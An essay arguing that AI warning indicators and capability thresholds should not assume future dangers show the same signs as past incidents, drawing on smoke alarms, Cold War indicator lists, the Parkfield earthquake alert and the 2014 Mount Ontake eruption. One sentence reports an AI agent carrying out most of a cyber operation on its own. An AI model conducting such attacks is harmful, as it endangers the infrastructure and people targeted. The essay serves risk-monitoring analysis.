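# Why AI warning indicators should not assume that precursors repeat the pattern of past incidents

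## What warning indicators are and how past incidents shape them

A warning indicator is an observable sign that people watch because they think it means harm is more likely. Volcanologists look for small earthquakes under a volcano, health agencies count visits to doctors, and intelligence services look for troop movements and call-ups of reservists. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the governments that regulate them now watch indicators too. They test what a model can do, read the text it produces while working on a problem, and collect incident reports.

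Most people who monitor for disasters choose their warning indicators by looking at past incidents. After a disaster, investigators ask what came before it and add what they find to the list of signs to watch for. This is useful because a sign that preceded one disaster can precede another. But it also tempts people to treat the absence of those signs as reassurance, which assumes that the next disaster will develop and show itself as the last one did. Past incidents may be poor evidence for that assumption.

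### The basic terms, with a smoke alarm as the example

Suppose a cigarette falls between the cushions of a sofa and the foam begins to smoulder. The smouldering is a precursor, which is an event or change that comes before a harm and is connected to it, whether or not anyone notices. Smoke in the hallway is the indicator, because the household has installed a device to detect it. The US National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) used a similarly broad definition of a precursor, which included outside events such as earthquakes as well as equipment failures and human errors.

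A smoke alarm is a tripwire, an indicator with a threshold and a response agreed in advance. It sounds at a set density of smoke, and the family knows to leave the house when it does. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations set a strict tripwire for smallpox, requiring governments to report any occurrence, however few people are ill. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) present this rule as a model for AI because it requires action before harm mounts.

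A miss is a danger for which the indicator gave no signal. This can happen because the device is slow or faulty, or because it is not designed to detect that kind of danger. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), most home smoke alarms respond only to smoke particles, so a boiler that leaks carbon monoxide will not set them off. CPSC's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) is based on visits to 1,060 American households. It found that about 99% had a smoke alarm, but 44% had smoke alarms and nothing to detect carbon monoxide. People in those homes can reasonably take silence from their alarms as evidence that nothing is on fire, but not that the boiler is safe.

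A false alarm is a signal with no danger behind it. In *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms* (Cleary, 2016), bread toasted in a test room gave off almost no measurable smoke, yet alarms with an ionization sensor, one of the two common types, still responded. People disconnect devices that repeatedly give false alarms. False alarms also limit how sensitive an indicator can usefully be. The National Academy of Engineering described this trade-off for systems that collect reports of precursors. If the reporting threshold is high, serious events go unreported, especially unforeseen ones, and if it is low, staff receive so many trivial reports that they stop taking the system seriously.

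If a sofa smoulders for an hour and goes out by itself, the household has had a near miss, which is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. If a small fire scorches the kitchen and the family then fits alarms in every room, the fire has served as a warning shot. In AI governance, a warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that is serious enough to change what people believe or do, though some writers reserve the term for events that are catastrophes in themselves. People decide how to respond to a tripwire beforehand, whereas they have to work out their response to a warning shot afterwards, if they respond at all. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers engineered pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure as candidates. It concludes that there may quite plausibly be no warning shot that brings about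 an adequate response.

### Where indicators come from

American intelligence agencies began compiling lists of indicators in about 1948, when they set out the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), written in the early 1970s as a classified textbook, is the fullest account of how such lists are made. Grabo was a senior researcher from 1950 to 1975 for the Watch Committee, the interagency body that looked for signs of attack. She used "indicator" for a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities, and "indication" for information that the adversary is taking it.

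Compilers of these lists, in her account, draw on three sources of knowledge:

- Logic or long historical precedent. Any country that means to attack has to supply its forces, move them or at least alert them, and issue the order.
- The military doctrine and practice of the particular country. Grabo credited this source with most of the refinements in the lists.
- The lessons of what that country did in a recent war or crisis.

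Grabo thought the lessons of a live crisis were especially valuable because theory cannot replace seeing what a country does. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave American analysts some of their best information on how Soviet forces mobilise, and they used it to revise their indicator lists. She preferred crises that had ended in fighting, since otherwise nobody could be sure which moves had been preparations for war. She also preferred recent crises. She wrote that China's intervention in Korea in 1950 was invaluable to study but could not serve as an absolute guide, because Chinese forces and procedures had changed since then.

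The three sources depend on the past to different degrees. No army can fight for long without ammunition, so an indicator based on ammunition movements would be valid even for an opponent with no history of war. An indicator taken from the events of 1968 is valid for as long as the same commanders keep working the same way. This difference is easy to miss when both indicators are on the same checklist.

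Grabo wrote that no indicator list is meant to be complete, and that each crisis brings developments that no one compiling a list had foreseen and that might never recur. Even a major crisis, with national mobilisation and plenty of open political activity, may produce only a small fraction of the items on a comprehensive list, and the best collection system will detect fewer still. The number of signs may even fall shortly before an attack. In her experience, merely ticking off items had never produced a warning. She thought much of the benefit came from compiling the lists, which made analysts work through in detail what an opponent would have to do.

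Engineers choose indicators in a similar way, often from reports of accidents and near misses. Nancy Leveson, who works on system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) that this method can identify only events that have already occurred. She prefers to start with the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and watch for signs that one of them is failing. For changes that designers can foresee, she proposes "signposts" with responses planned in advance, which are similar to tripwires.

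Thresholds also reflect the past, as smoke alarms show. In 2008, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) burned and smouldered upholstered chairs in 24 full-scale experiments. Ionization alarms sounded before photoelectric ones, the other common type, in all 12 flaming fires, but photoelectric alarms usually did better in smouldering fires. NIST's *Smoke Alarm Research* also records that people now have less time to escape than a similar study found in the 1970s, partly because modern sofas and mattresses burn faster. The American test standard did not include fires of polyurethane foam, the usual filling of modern furniture, until 2015. Cleary then tested 45 models on sale at the time and found that probably none would meet the new requirements. NIST found that either type of alarm gives people time to escape most house fires, but manufacturers had designed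 these alarms to pass an older and narrower set of tests.

### What silence is worth

How much reassurance should people take from an indicator that stays quiet? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer once three numbers are fixed. Let *p* be the chance of danger before anyone looks at the indicator. Let *s* be its sensitivity, the share of real dangers for which it gives a signal. Let *f* be the share of safe situations in which it gives a false alarm. Then

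P(danger, given silence) = *p*(1 − *s*) / ( *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) )

If the prior chance of danger is 10%, about 1,000 of every 10,000 situations are dangerous. An indicator that catches 95% of dangers and never gives a false alarm will signal 950 of them and miss 50. It will also stay silent in the 9,000 safe situations. So when the indicator is silent, the chance of danger is 50 in 9,050, or about 0.55%, roughly an eighteenth of the prior.

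Now suppose that only half of all dangers arise through the mechanism the indicator monitors. It still detects 95% of those, but none of the rest. Of the 1,000 dangers, 500 arise through that mechanism, and 475 of them produce a signal. The indicator misses the other 25 and all 500 that arise in other ways. That leaves 525 dangers among the 9,525 cases without a signal, or about 5.5%, so the absence of a signal reduces the risk by slightly less than half.

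| Dangers that take the watched route | Share of those that the indicator catches | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 0.55% |
| 90% | 95% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 5.3% |
| None | any | 10% |

When half the dangers take a route that the indicator does not watch, perfecting its sensor lowers the risk that remains after silence only from 5.5% to 5.3%, because about 95% of that risk comes from the unwatched route. False alarms change this risk very little. If the indicator also went off in a tenth of safe situations, the risk after silence would be 6.1% instead of 5.5%, or 0.61% instead of 0.55% for an indicator that covers every route. But an alarm would no longer prove that there was danger, since even the indicator that covers every route would be right only about half the time when it sounded.

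A test against past incidents may not show which row of the table applies. If every recorded incident took the watched route, the indicator will catch about 95% of them whether or not other routes exist. A longer record helps. Suppose that half of all dangers take another route and that incidents are independent. Three incidents would then all take the watched route one time in eight, while ten would do so about one time in a thousand. A rarer route is harder to rule out. If a tenth of dangers take it, it will be absent from a record of ten incidents about 35% of the time. This all assumes that the mix of routes stays the same while the record builds up.

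An indicator can also stay silent because someone has changed it. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a release of toxic gas in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history, a refrigeration unit was meant to keep the stored chemical cool. Leveson recounts that when the plant shut the unit down, most likely to save money, it also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm. The tank could then warm up without setting off the alarm, so the alarm no longer gave early warning of rising temperatures.

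### Two claims about past incidents

There is little reason to doubt that past incidents are useful evidence. Near misses are usually far more common than accidents, so they provide information where there is little accident data, and they can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the Concorde crash of 2000 and the train crash at Paddington in London both followed near misses that contained parts of the eventual accident. Leveson, who doubts estimates of likelihood, accepts that historical data work well when a system's design and use have changed very little.

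The other claim is that the next danger will show the same signs as the last. The usefulness of past incidents does not establish this, yet anyone who is reassured when an indicator shows no warning relies on it. The claim can hold for a long time in a stable system and fail when the technology changes. Leveson's example is the Boeing 787's lithium-ion battery, which was assumed to fail once in 10 million flight hours but failed twice in the first 52,000. Collecting more measurements does not solve the problem by itself. Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, and by Leveson's account none of them helped to predict the accident.

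Even when a disaster has precursors, careful watchers can miss them because they were not on anyone's list. Leveson agrees that there are always warning signs before a major accident, but says people may be able to recognise them only in hindsight. In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), William Corcoran, a nuclear safety consultant, likewise complains that everybody can name the precursors of *Challenger* or Three Mile Island afterwards.

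People who monitor AI are especially prone to assume that warning signs will repeat, because they have few incidents to learn from and those few are recent and vivid. Psychologists have found that people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and Leveson lists this among the biases that distort the choice of indicators. Institutions have a similar tendency. Gomez and colleagues applied a set of escalation criteria to ten AI incidents and concluded that where definitions are incomplete, thresholds default to the types of harm already defined. Slow psychological harm and large-scale manipulation fit those types poorly. The same tendency may affect capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed.

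Old data mislead most when systems change quickly, and AI systems change within months. The best-known cyberattacks on infrastructure, on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 and on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, all came before capable AI agents. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disrupted a cyber operation in which an agent built on its own model had carried out most of the work by itself. An indicator based on the earlier attacks would be designed to detect teams of people working at human speed.

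## The Parkfield earthquake alert and the foreshocks of 1934 and 1966

Faults in the Earth's crust change far more slowly than AI systems, so past earthquakes should be a better guide to the next one than past cyberattacks are to the next attack. Seismologists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) tested this at Parkfield, a town very close to the San Andreas fault in central California. In 1985 they predicted when the next earthquake there would occur, then based a public alert scheme on the signs that had preceded earlier ones.

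### The prediction of 1985

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or once every 22 years on average. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) reports that the last two began at the same place beneath Middle Mountain and broke the fault towards the south-east. Each came 17 minutes after a foreshock, a smaller earthquake that occurs shortly before a larger one nearby. Both foreshocks had a magnitude of 5.1, and their seismograms were almost identical. Bakun and Lindh, who worked for the USGS, concluded that this stretch of the fault produces a "characteristic" earthquake, one that recurs at the same place with the same size and manner of rupture.

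Their model of the timing was simple. The movement of the plates loads the fault at a constant rate, the fault must break when the stress reaches a fixed limit, and each characteristic earthquake releases the same amount of stress. A disturbance can occasionally set one off early, but none can be late. The gaps between the known earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, which look regular only if the 1934 earthquake came about a decade too soon. Bakun and Lindh treated it as an early failure, left it out, and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

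year = 21.71 × *n* + 1836.2

Here *n* is the earthquake's place in the series, with 1857 as number 1. The seventh earthquake was therefore due around the start of 1988. The 95% confidence interval was 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, so the earthquake should have come before 1993.

Bakun and Lindh were more cautious in the paper's endnotes. In one, they wrote that the 95% interval had extremely limited significance with so few data. They added that a separate analysis put the chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993 at 67%, compared with 31% if earthquakes came at random. When the director of the USGS announced the prediction in April 1985, the public heard a figure of 90%.

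In another endnote, Bakun and Lindh said that foreshocks of magnitude 5 had probably not preceded the earthquakes of 1881, 1901 or 1922, because nobody had reported feeling any and the seismograph at Berkeley showed none in 1922. The most conspicuous precursor at Parkfield had thus come before only two of the five earthquakes since 1881.

### How the alert worked

The USGS and its partners turned Parkfield into the most densely instrumented earthquake zone in the world. Roeloffs and Langbein, in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994), list 21 networks of instruments used to look for precursors. The six networks with alert thresholds measured small earthquakes, slow slip at the surface (creep), strain in the rock, the magnetic field, the water level in wells, and distances across the fault.

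*The USGS plan for short-term prediction of the anticipated Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, 1988) says that a short-term warning might be possible if the next earthquake followed the pattern of the earlier ones. The plan therefore concentrated on the precursors reported for those earthquakes, especially in 1934 and 1966. The designers based the seismic thresholds on the foreshocks and the creep thresholds on two anecdotes about 1966. Visiting Japanese seismologists had noticed fresh cracks along the fault 12 days before the earthquake, and an irrigation pipe that crossed the fault had broken nine hours before it. If slow slip caused both, creepmeters should detect it before the next earthquake. The other four networks had no record from 1966 to draw on, so the designers set their thresholds by how rarely a signal of a given size occurs.

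For earthquakes, the scheme worked as follows:

1. A shock beneath Middle Mountain raised the alert to level D at magnitude 1.5, C at 2.5, B at 3.5 and A at 4.5. Shocks elsewhere on the Parkfield section could raise it only to D or C.
2. At level C or above, the USGS notified California's Office of Emergency Services.
3. At level A, that office warned the public and seven counties that there was a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours.
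4. If no such earthquake came in that time, the alert expired and the USGS counted it as a false alarm.

The state also posted a brochure about the prediction and the alert levels to more than 122,000 households.

The 37% figure rested on the same few events. Michael and Jones (1995), in *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California*, worked out how the designers had arrived at it. The designers assumed that half of Parkfield's main earthquakes would have foreshocks and that the largest foreshock would be magnitude 5, as in 1934 and 1966. With a main earthquake every 21.7 years, that makes 0.5 / 21.7, or about 0.023, foreshocks a year. Shocks of magnitude 4.5 or more occurred beneath Middle Mountain at a rate of about 0.12 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a chance of about 20% that such a shock is a foreshock.

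The designers multiplied this by 0.79 to confine it to the next three days, which left about 16%. They then raised it to 37% by using the 1985 prediction, which put the chance of a main earthquake at 15% a year, about three times what an average gap of 22 years would imply. More than half of the 37% therefore depended on the 1985 model, which had left out 1934.

### The false alarm and the end of the window

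At 10:28 p.m. on 19 October 1992, with ten weeks of the prediction window left, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck beneath Middle Mountain. Twenty-four minutes later, the USGS declared the first level A alert. *Social Response to the First "A" Alert of the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction* (Fitzpatrick and O'Brien, 1992) describes how state officials alerted the seven counties, the highway patrol and the operators of dams, pipelines and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant, and issued a news release at 1 a.m. The alert expired three days later without a larger earthquake.

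This did not surprise the designers, who had expected a level A alert about every 55 months and two in three alerts to be false. Roeloffs and Langbein add that the shock struck 5 km south-east of the earlier foreshocks and most closely resembled one from 1975 that no large earthquake had followed. The false alarm did not obviously damage public trust. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), which advised the USGS, had asked a group of experts to review the experiment. The NEPEC Working Group's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994) describes the alert as a realistic fire drill and the counties' response as overwhelmingly positive. A second level A alert, in November 1993, was also false.

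Signs borrowed from earthquakes elsewhere were no more reliable. The water level in a well on Middle Mountain dropped several times a year, resembling precursors reported elsewhere, but no magnitude 6 earthquake followed. Two groups of researchers noticed that small earthquakes had become rarer from 1986. One group took this for the quiet that some seismologists expect before a large earthquake, and forecast the main shock for no later than March 1992. USGS seismologists then showed that the apparent lull came from changes in how the catalogue's magnitudes had been computed.

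The window closed on 31 December 1992. The NEPEC Working Group concluded that the model was too simple for Parkfield. The model required the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes to be the same, but surveys had shown that the ground moved by different amounts in each. The group thought that Bakun and Lindh should have allowed for the chance that their assumptions were wrong. It put the probability of an earthquake at about 10% a year.

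Other estimates varied widely with the choice of data. Roeloffs and Langbein compare three calculations of the chance, as of October 1993, that the earthquake would come before 1995. The chance was 30% if the gaps between Parkfield earthquakes varied as much as those on other faults around the world, 15% if they varied as much as Parkfield's own record suggested, and 9% if the series also included two smaller earthquakes, from 1877 and 1908, that another researcher had identified from historical sources.

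Michael and Jones recalculated the alert probabilities using the average behaviour of similar faults in California instead of the two Parkfield foreshocks. A magnitude 4.5 shock in the original Middle Mountain zone then implied a 7% chance of the main earthquake within three days. The chance was 4% if the zone covered the whole Parkfield section, and only 13% even if it was drawn tightly around the 1966 foreshock. They asked how much anyone should rely on an almost exact repeat of 1934 and 1966. They preferred to watch the whole section, since the next rupture might start somewhere else along the edge of the locked part of the fault.

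The USGS revised the scheme but kept the old pattern as the seismic test for the highest alert level. In a later USGS table, with probabilities dated 1996, a magnitude 4.7 shock near Middle Mountain leads only to level B. To reach level A on seismic evidence, the foreshock of 1934 and 1966 would have to recur, and seismologists would have to recognise it by its waveforms and location. This made false alarms less likely, but it also tied the public warning more closely to precedent. Michael and Jones had objected to a similar proposal because seismologists had observed this foreshock only twice and so could not tell how often it might occur without a larger earthquake following.

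### The earthquake of 28 September 2004

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came at 10:15 on the morning of 28 September 2004, nearly twelve years after the window had closed, and broke the expected section of the fault. But the *Preliminary Earthquake Report* (2004) from CISN, California's seismic network, placed the epicentre 11 km south-south-east of Parkfield, towards the opposite end of the section from Middle Mountain. Langbein, Borcherdt and colleagues (2005), in *Preliminary report on the 28 September 2004, M 6.0 Parkfield, California earthquake*, found that the rupture started beneath Gold Hill and ran north-west to Middle Mountain, in the opposite direction to the 1966 rupture.

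| | 1966 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | About 6 | 6.0 |
| Starting point | Beneath Middle Mountain | Beneath Gold Hill |
| Main direction of rupture | South-east | North-west |
| Foreshock of about magnitude 5 | 17 minutes before | None |
| Other reported signs | Cracks 12 days before, broken pipe 9 hours before | None that was statistically significant |

In the last two rows, the 1966 entries come from Bakun and Lindh. The 2004 entries come from *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006), which surveyed the results from the seismic, strain, magnetic and electrical instruments and the water wells. In the terms used earlier, the 2004 earthquake was a miss. Harris and Arrowsmith also point out that the earthquakes of 1901 and 1922 had no magnitude 5 foreshocks, so the local record already included earthquakes without this sign.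 The designers of the alert had relied on the earthquakes of 1934 and 1966, which were then the most recent and the best recorded.

Even if a foreshock had occurred, it might not have produced a public warning. Under the original rules, only shocks near Middle Mountain could raise the alert to level A or B, so a magnitude 5 foreshock beneath Gold Hill would have raised it to level C at most. Under the later rules, such a foreshock still would not have raised the alert to level A, because it would not have repeated the foreshocks of 1934 and 1966.

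The 2004 earthquake may still have had a precursor that was too small to detect. Roeloffs and Langbein had described this limit ten years earlier. In the magnitude 4.7 earthquake of October 1992, about a square kilometre of the fault slipped by some 20 cm, and the borehole strainmeters were the only instruments measuring slow deformation that were sensitive enough to record it. They would have missed the same slip if it had taken two or three days instead of seconds. Research summarised by Harris and Arrowsmith suggests that the 2004 rupture grew from a patch probably less than 30 metres across. The lack of a recorded signal is therefore good evidence that no large precursor occurred near the instruments, but only weak evidence that no small one did.

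### Was the experiment a failure?

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the prediction certainly failed. The earthquake came late and differed in character from the one predicted, and a simple hypothesis with no special pattern would also have led people to expect an earthquake like the one that occurred. They add that the prediction was too vague in several respects to count as a prediction. They also object more broadly that the characteristic model, at Parkfield and elsewhere, rests largely on selected data that may be biased because researchers took them out of context. Later versions of the model have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to prove wrong.

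The treatment of the 1934 earthquake supports this criticism. Bakun and Lindh set it aside, which removed the shortest and longest of only five gaps between earthquakes. The remaining record looked much more regular than the full one, and this led to the narrow window. They had a physical reason to exclude 1934, since an unusual run of foreshocks might have set that earthquake off early, but they had only one such case.

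Defenders of the experiment reply that it succeeded as measurement. Harris and Arrowsmith call the 2004 earthquake the best recorded in the world up to that time, and they credit the optimism about prediction with getting the instruments there. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) write in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that no large earthquake had previously struck in the middle of a dense network designed to record it. The NEPEC Working Group had recommended continuing the experiment for much the same reason, because Parkfield was still the most likely place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake.

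This reply is sound, but it does not justify the alert. Past earthquakes were a good guide to where the next one would strike and how large it would be, which helps people decide where to put instruments, but a poor guide to its date, its starting point and the signs before it. A short-term warning depends on those signs. The instruments also made the negative result useful, because with only a few seismographs in the area, nobody could have said with much confidence that the earthquake had come without a detectable precursor.

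### Haicheng, Tangshan and how often foreshocks occur

Hopes for earthquake prediction were high before Parkfield because of a success in China. Chinese seismologists had alerted the north-eastern city of Haicheng before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck it on 4 February 1975. A burst of small earthquakes over the preceding days had helped prompt the warning. Roeloffs and Langbein write that prediction research then seemed on the verge of a breakthrough. They mention public warnings before two more earthquakes, in China in 1976 and in Japan in 1978, but say that nobody had repeated these early successes when they wrote.

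Less than 18 months after Haicheng, on 28 July 1976, an earthquake of similar size destroyed the Chinese city of Tangshan and killed about 242,000 people by the official count. Seismologists had been concerned about the wider region for some time and had noticed some anomalies there. But Tangshan had no foreshock sequence like Haicheng's, and the authorities gave the city no general warning. Anyone who expected a burst of small earthquakes first, as at Haicheng, would have had no reason for alarm that night.

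Foreshocks are common but far from universal, so Haicheng and Tangshan are both ordinary cases. Roeloffs and Langbein cite research that found foreshocks before about 35% of southern Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. Michael and Jones looked at 33 earthquakes of at least that size on Californian faults that slip sideways, as the San Andreas does. Of these, 17 had a foreshock of magnitude 2 or more in the preceding three days.

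Large foreshocks are rarer. By the estimate that Michael and Jones used, only about 15% of such earthquakes have a foreshock within one unit of their own magnitude, and about a quarter have one within 1.5 units. At Parkfield, two of the last four earthquakes before 2004 had a foreshock within about one unit. This apparent local pattern could be due to chance, because at an average rate of 15%, two or more out of four earthquakes would have such a foreshock about 11% of the time.

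By these figures, the absence of a foreshock was only weak evidence that no earthquake was coming. A magnitude 4.5 shock is 1.5 units below a magnitude 6 earthquake, so on the Californian average, an alert that waits for such a shock would precede about 25% of magnitude 6 earthquakes. If no such shock occurs, the chance of a main earthquake in the next few days falls by only about a quarter. If one does occur, nobody can tell at the time whether it is a foreshock, because that depends on whether a larger earthquake follows.

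Bakun and colleagues concluded from the 2004 earthquake that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. They recommended improving forecasts of where the ground will shake most and how strongly. In 2023 the geophysicists Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that they had combined satellite positioning records from before 90 large earthquakes and found signs of slip that accelerated for about two hours beforehand. Other geophysicists soon found that the signal largely disappeared when they removed noise shared by neighbouring stations. Bletery and Nocquet acknowledged that, even if the signal is real, existing instruments could not detect it before an individual earthquake.

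## The 2014 Mount Ontake eruption and the missing signs of 2007

Mount Ontake, a volcano in central Japan, showed its main warning sign 17 days before it erupted on 27 September 2014, whereas the sign that seismologists had copied from earlier earthquakes into their Parkfield alert thresholds never appeared. The Ontake sign exceeded the official threshold, but officials left the alert at its lowest level, mainly because other signs that had come before the previous eruption, in 2007, were weak or absent. The 2014 eruption killed 58 people and left five missing, making it Japan's worst volcanic disaster since 1926.

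### What level 1 told hikers

Japan grades volcanoes from level 1 to level 5. The scheme has applied to Ontake since March 2008, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準とその解説* (2025), a commentary on the criteria for each level there. Level 2 means that a small eruption has begun or may begin, and that people should stay about 1 km away from the crater. Level 3 extends the restrictions towards the nearest homes, and levels 4 and 5 concern evacuation.

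In 2014, level 1 was labelled "normal", according to Jiji Press' report on the lawsuit over the eruption, *御嶽山噴火、二審も遺族ら敗訴 気象庁の義務違反否定* (2024). A hiker who checked the alert level that September would have found no reason to avoid the summit.

The agency's written criteria for raising the alert to level 2 included 50 or more volcanic earthquakes in a day and six or more episodes a day of volcanic tremor, a prolonged shaking that volcanologists associate with moving fluids. In a marginal note, the agency called the criteria a guide and told staff to consider other data as well.

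### The signals of September 2014

The Tokyo High Court's judgment in the lawsuit, which the Courts of Japan have published, gives the fullest account of what officials knew. Seismometers recorded 52 volcanic earthquakes on 10 September and 85 on 11 September, the highest daily counts since the 2007 eruption. Both days met the criterion. Low-frequency earthquakes, which have the same mechanism as tremor, followed in very small numbers: one on 14 September, two on 16 September and two on 24 September. The agency detected no tremor in those two weeks.

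At a weekly meeting on 25 September, a participant suggested that the mountain might be swelling. Over the previous month, two satellite positioning stations, one north-west and one north-east of the summit, had each moved 7 mm away from it. But the station nearest the summit had moved only 2 mm, and not directly away from it. The north-eastern station had also moved 6 mm in the same weeks of 2013, when there was no eruption. The participants concluded that the movement did not stand out from the noise.

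The clearest signals came only minutes before the volcano erupted at 11:52, and the agency had not yet issued a warning. *Special issue "The phreatic eruption of Mt. Ontake volcano in 2014"* (Yamaoka, Geshi et al., 2016) reports that seismometers and tiltmeters detected precursors about ten minutes before the eruption. *Shallow pressure sources associated with the 2007 and 2014 phreatic eruptions* (Takagi and Onizawa, 2016) reports that the ground began to tilt at 11:45, rising towards the summit at an accelerating rate.

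The 2014 eruption came shortly before midday on a clear weekend after several wet ones, when many hikers were near the top. An eruption in 1979 had thrown out about twice as much material and killed nobody. In 2014, most of the falling rocks landed within 1 km of the crater, roughly the area that a level 2 alert would have closed.

### Why the alert stayed at level 1

The agency compared the unrest with what had happened in 2007. According to Yamaoka and colleagues, it did not raise the alert level mainly because there were far fewer low-frequency earthquakes than in 2007 and no tremor or deformation had been detected.

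| | Before the 2007 eruption | Before the 2014 eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Most earthquakes in one day | 164 | 85 |
| Start of the increase in earthquakes | About three months before | About two weeks before |
| First detected tremor | About two months before | About ten minutes before |
| Change in distance between positioning stations | Up to 2 cm | Under 1 cm, hard to tell from noise |
| Result | A tiny eruption that nobody saw | 63 people dead or missing |

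Outside experts did not object. On 17 September, the agency emailed several academics saying it was not considering a higher alert level unless the activity changed further. One professor later testified that the message had made him uneasy, but that he did not know enough to argue against it.

The comparison with 2007 was weak for two reasons. The 2007 eruption was the only earlier one at Ontake with sufficiently complete records, so the full pattern came from a single case. It was also a poor guide to how dangerous the next eruption would be, because it was much smaller than the 2014 eruption even though the signals before it were stronger. The agency now warns that the strength of the earthquakes and deformation before an eruption is not necessarily proportional to the eruption's size.

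Officials also made a logical error by giving so much weight to the missing signs. The absence of tremor and deformation was a reason to lower the estimated risk somewhat, but the earthquakes were still evidence of danger. Each sign was a separate reason for concern, and officials came close to treating them as conditions that all had to occur together.

### How a steam eruption can begin with little warning

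Most signs volcanologists use to forecast eruptions come from fluid moving underground. Magma rising from several kilometres down has to open a path through the rock, which can cause earthquakes and lift the ground for weeks or months. The 2014 eruption was phreatic, meaning that steam drove it and no fresh magma came out. Chemical evidence from the ash suggests that the water and rock were at about 270–280 °C. Water that hot stays liquid only under pressure. If the pressure drops, some of it rapidly turns to steam, and the expansion can break the rock above.

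The source was less than 2 km beneath the crater and possibly less than 1 km. Hot water and steam also flow far more easily than magma. Yamaoka and colleagues write that, for these reasons, the fluid may start to move only minutes before a phreatic eruption.

The 2007 eruption was phreatic too, but it followed a large disturbance at depth. Takagi and Onizawa estimate that a crack more than 5 km below sea level opened by about 5.5 million cubic metres beforehand, probably as magma filled it. They found very little change at depth before the 2014 eruption. They think the water system near the surface had remained active since 2007, and magma already under the volcano set it off again.

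The shallow sources of the two eruptions were much more alike. Takagi and Onizawa estimated that the area just beneath the vents swelled by 0.28 million cubic metres between surveys in 2005 and 2007, and by 0.38 million in the last seven minutes before the 2014 eruption, assuming that the later swelling came from the same place. The early swelling that officials remembered from 2007 was therefore mostly a sign of deep magma, and the volcano could erupt without a fresh supply of it.

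### What researchers later found in the data

After the eruption, seismologists searched the recordings for small earthquakes that resembled known ones. They found that activity had begun to increase on 6 September, four days before the count passed 50. In the last ten minutes before the eruption, the earthquakes moved upwards, perhaps because hot fluid was rising. Another group found that the directions of stress in the rock beneath the craters had changed beforehand.

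The evidence for earlier deformation is less certain. Two researchers combined the records of several positioning stations to reduce the noise and found slight swelling that began about a month before the eruption. Yamaoka and colleagues accept this as confirmation that minor deformation occurred near the summit. But Japan's Geospatial Information Authority said that the increase in distance between stations was about as large as the noise, that weather could also have caused it, and that nobody could say for certain that the mountain had swollen.

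Other possible precursors would have been hard to use at the time. The ratio of two forms of helium in gas near the crater rose between 2000 and 2014, possibly because of magma at depth, but researchers had taken only 13 samples in 33 years. The pressure in a borehole 10 km from the summit, which had dropped before the 2007 eruption, did not change in 2014.

### How often similar unrest ends quietly

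People who know that the volcano erupted can easily overrate the signs that came before. Ontake also had more than 50 earthquakes in a day in 1988 and 1992, and no eruption followed. The High Court added that many volcanoes have a burst of earthquakes, a lull and then low-frequency earthquakes or tremor without erupting. Nobody has found a reliable way to tell these cases from the ones that end in an eruption.

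Yet the daily count had reached 50 in four episodes before September 2014, and eruptions followed two of them, in 1991 and 2007. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they do not suggest that the sign was usually harmless.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing tremor could have changed this. Suppose that the earthquake count alone put the chance of an eruption at 50%. Tremor had come well before the eruptions in both 1991 and 2007, but if only 70% of Ontake's eruptions had such early tremor, two in a row would still have it about half the time. Suppose also that harmless unrest never brings tremor, which makes its absence as reassuring as possible. The chance of an eruption after two weeks without tremor is then

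0.3 / (0.3 + 1) ≈ 23%

The true figure could have been much higher or lower, and it includes eruptions as small as the one in 2007. But even a much lower chance would have been a reason to keep people away from the crater for a few weeks.

### What the courts decided

Thirty-two plaintiffs, made up of bereaved relatives and injured hikers, sued the national government and Nagano Prefecture for ¥376 million, or about $2.5 million according to The Japan Times (2024). In July 2022, the Matsumoto branch of the Nagano District Court found that agency officials had breached their duty of care by keeping the alert at level 1 without properly examining the possible deformation. The court dismissed the claim because it could not conclude that a higher level would have led to a closure in time to save the victims.

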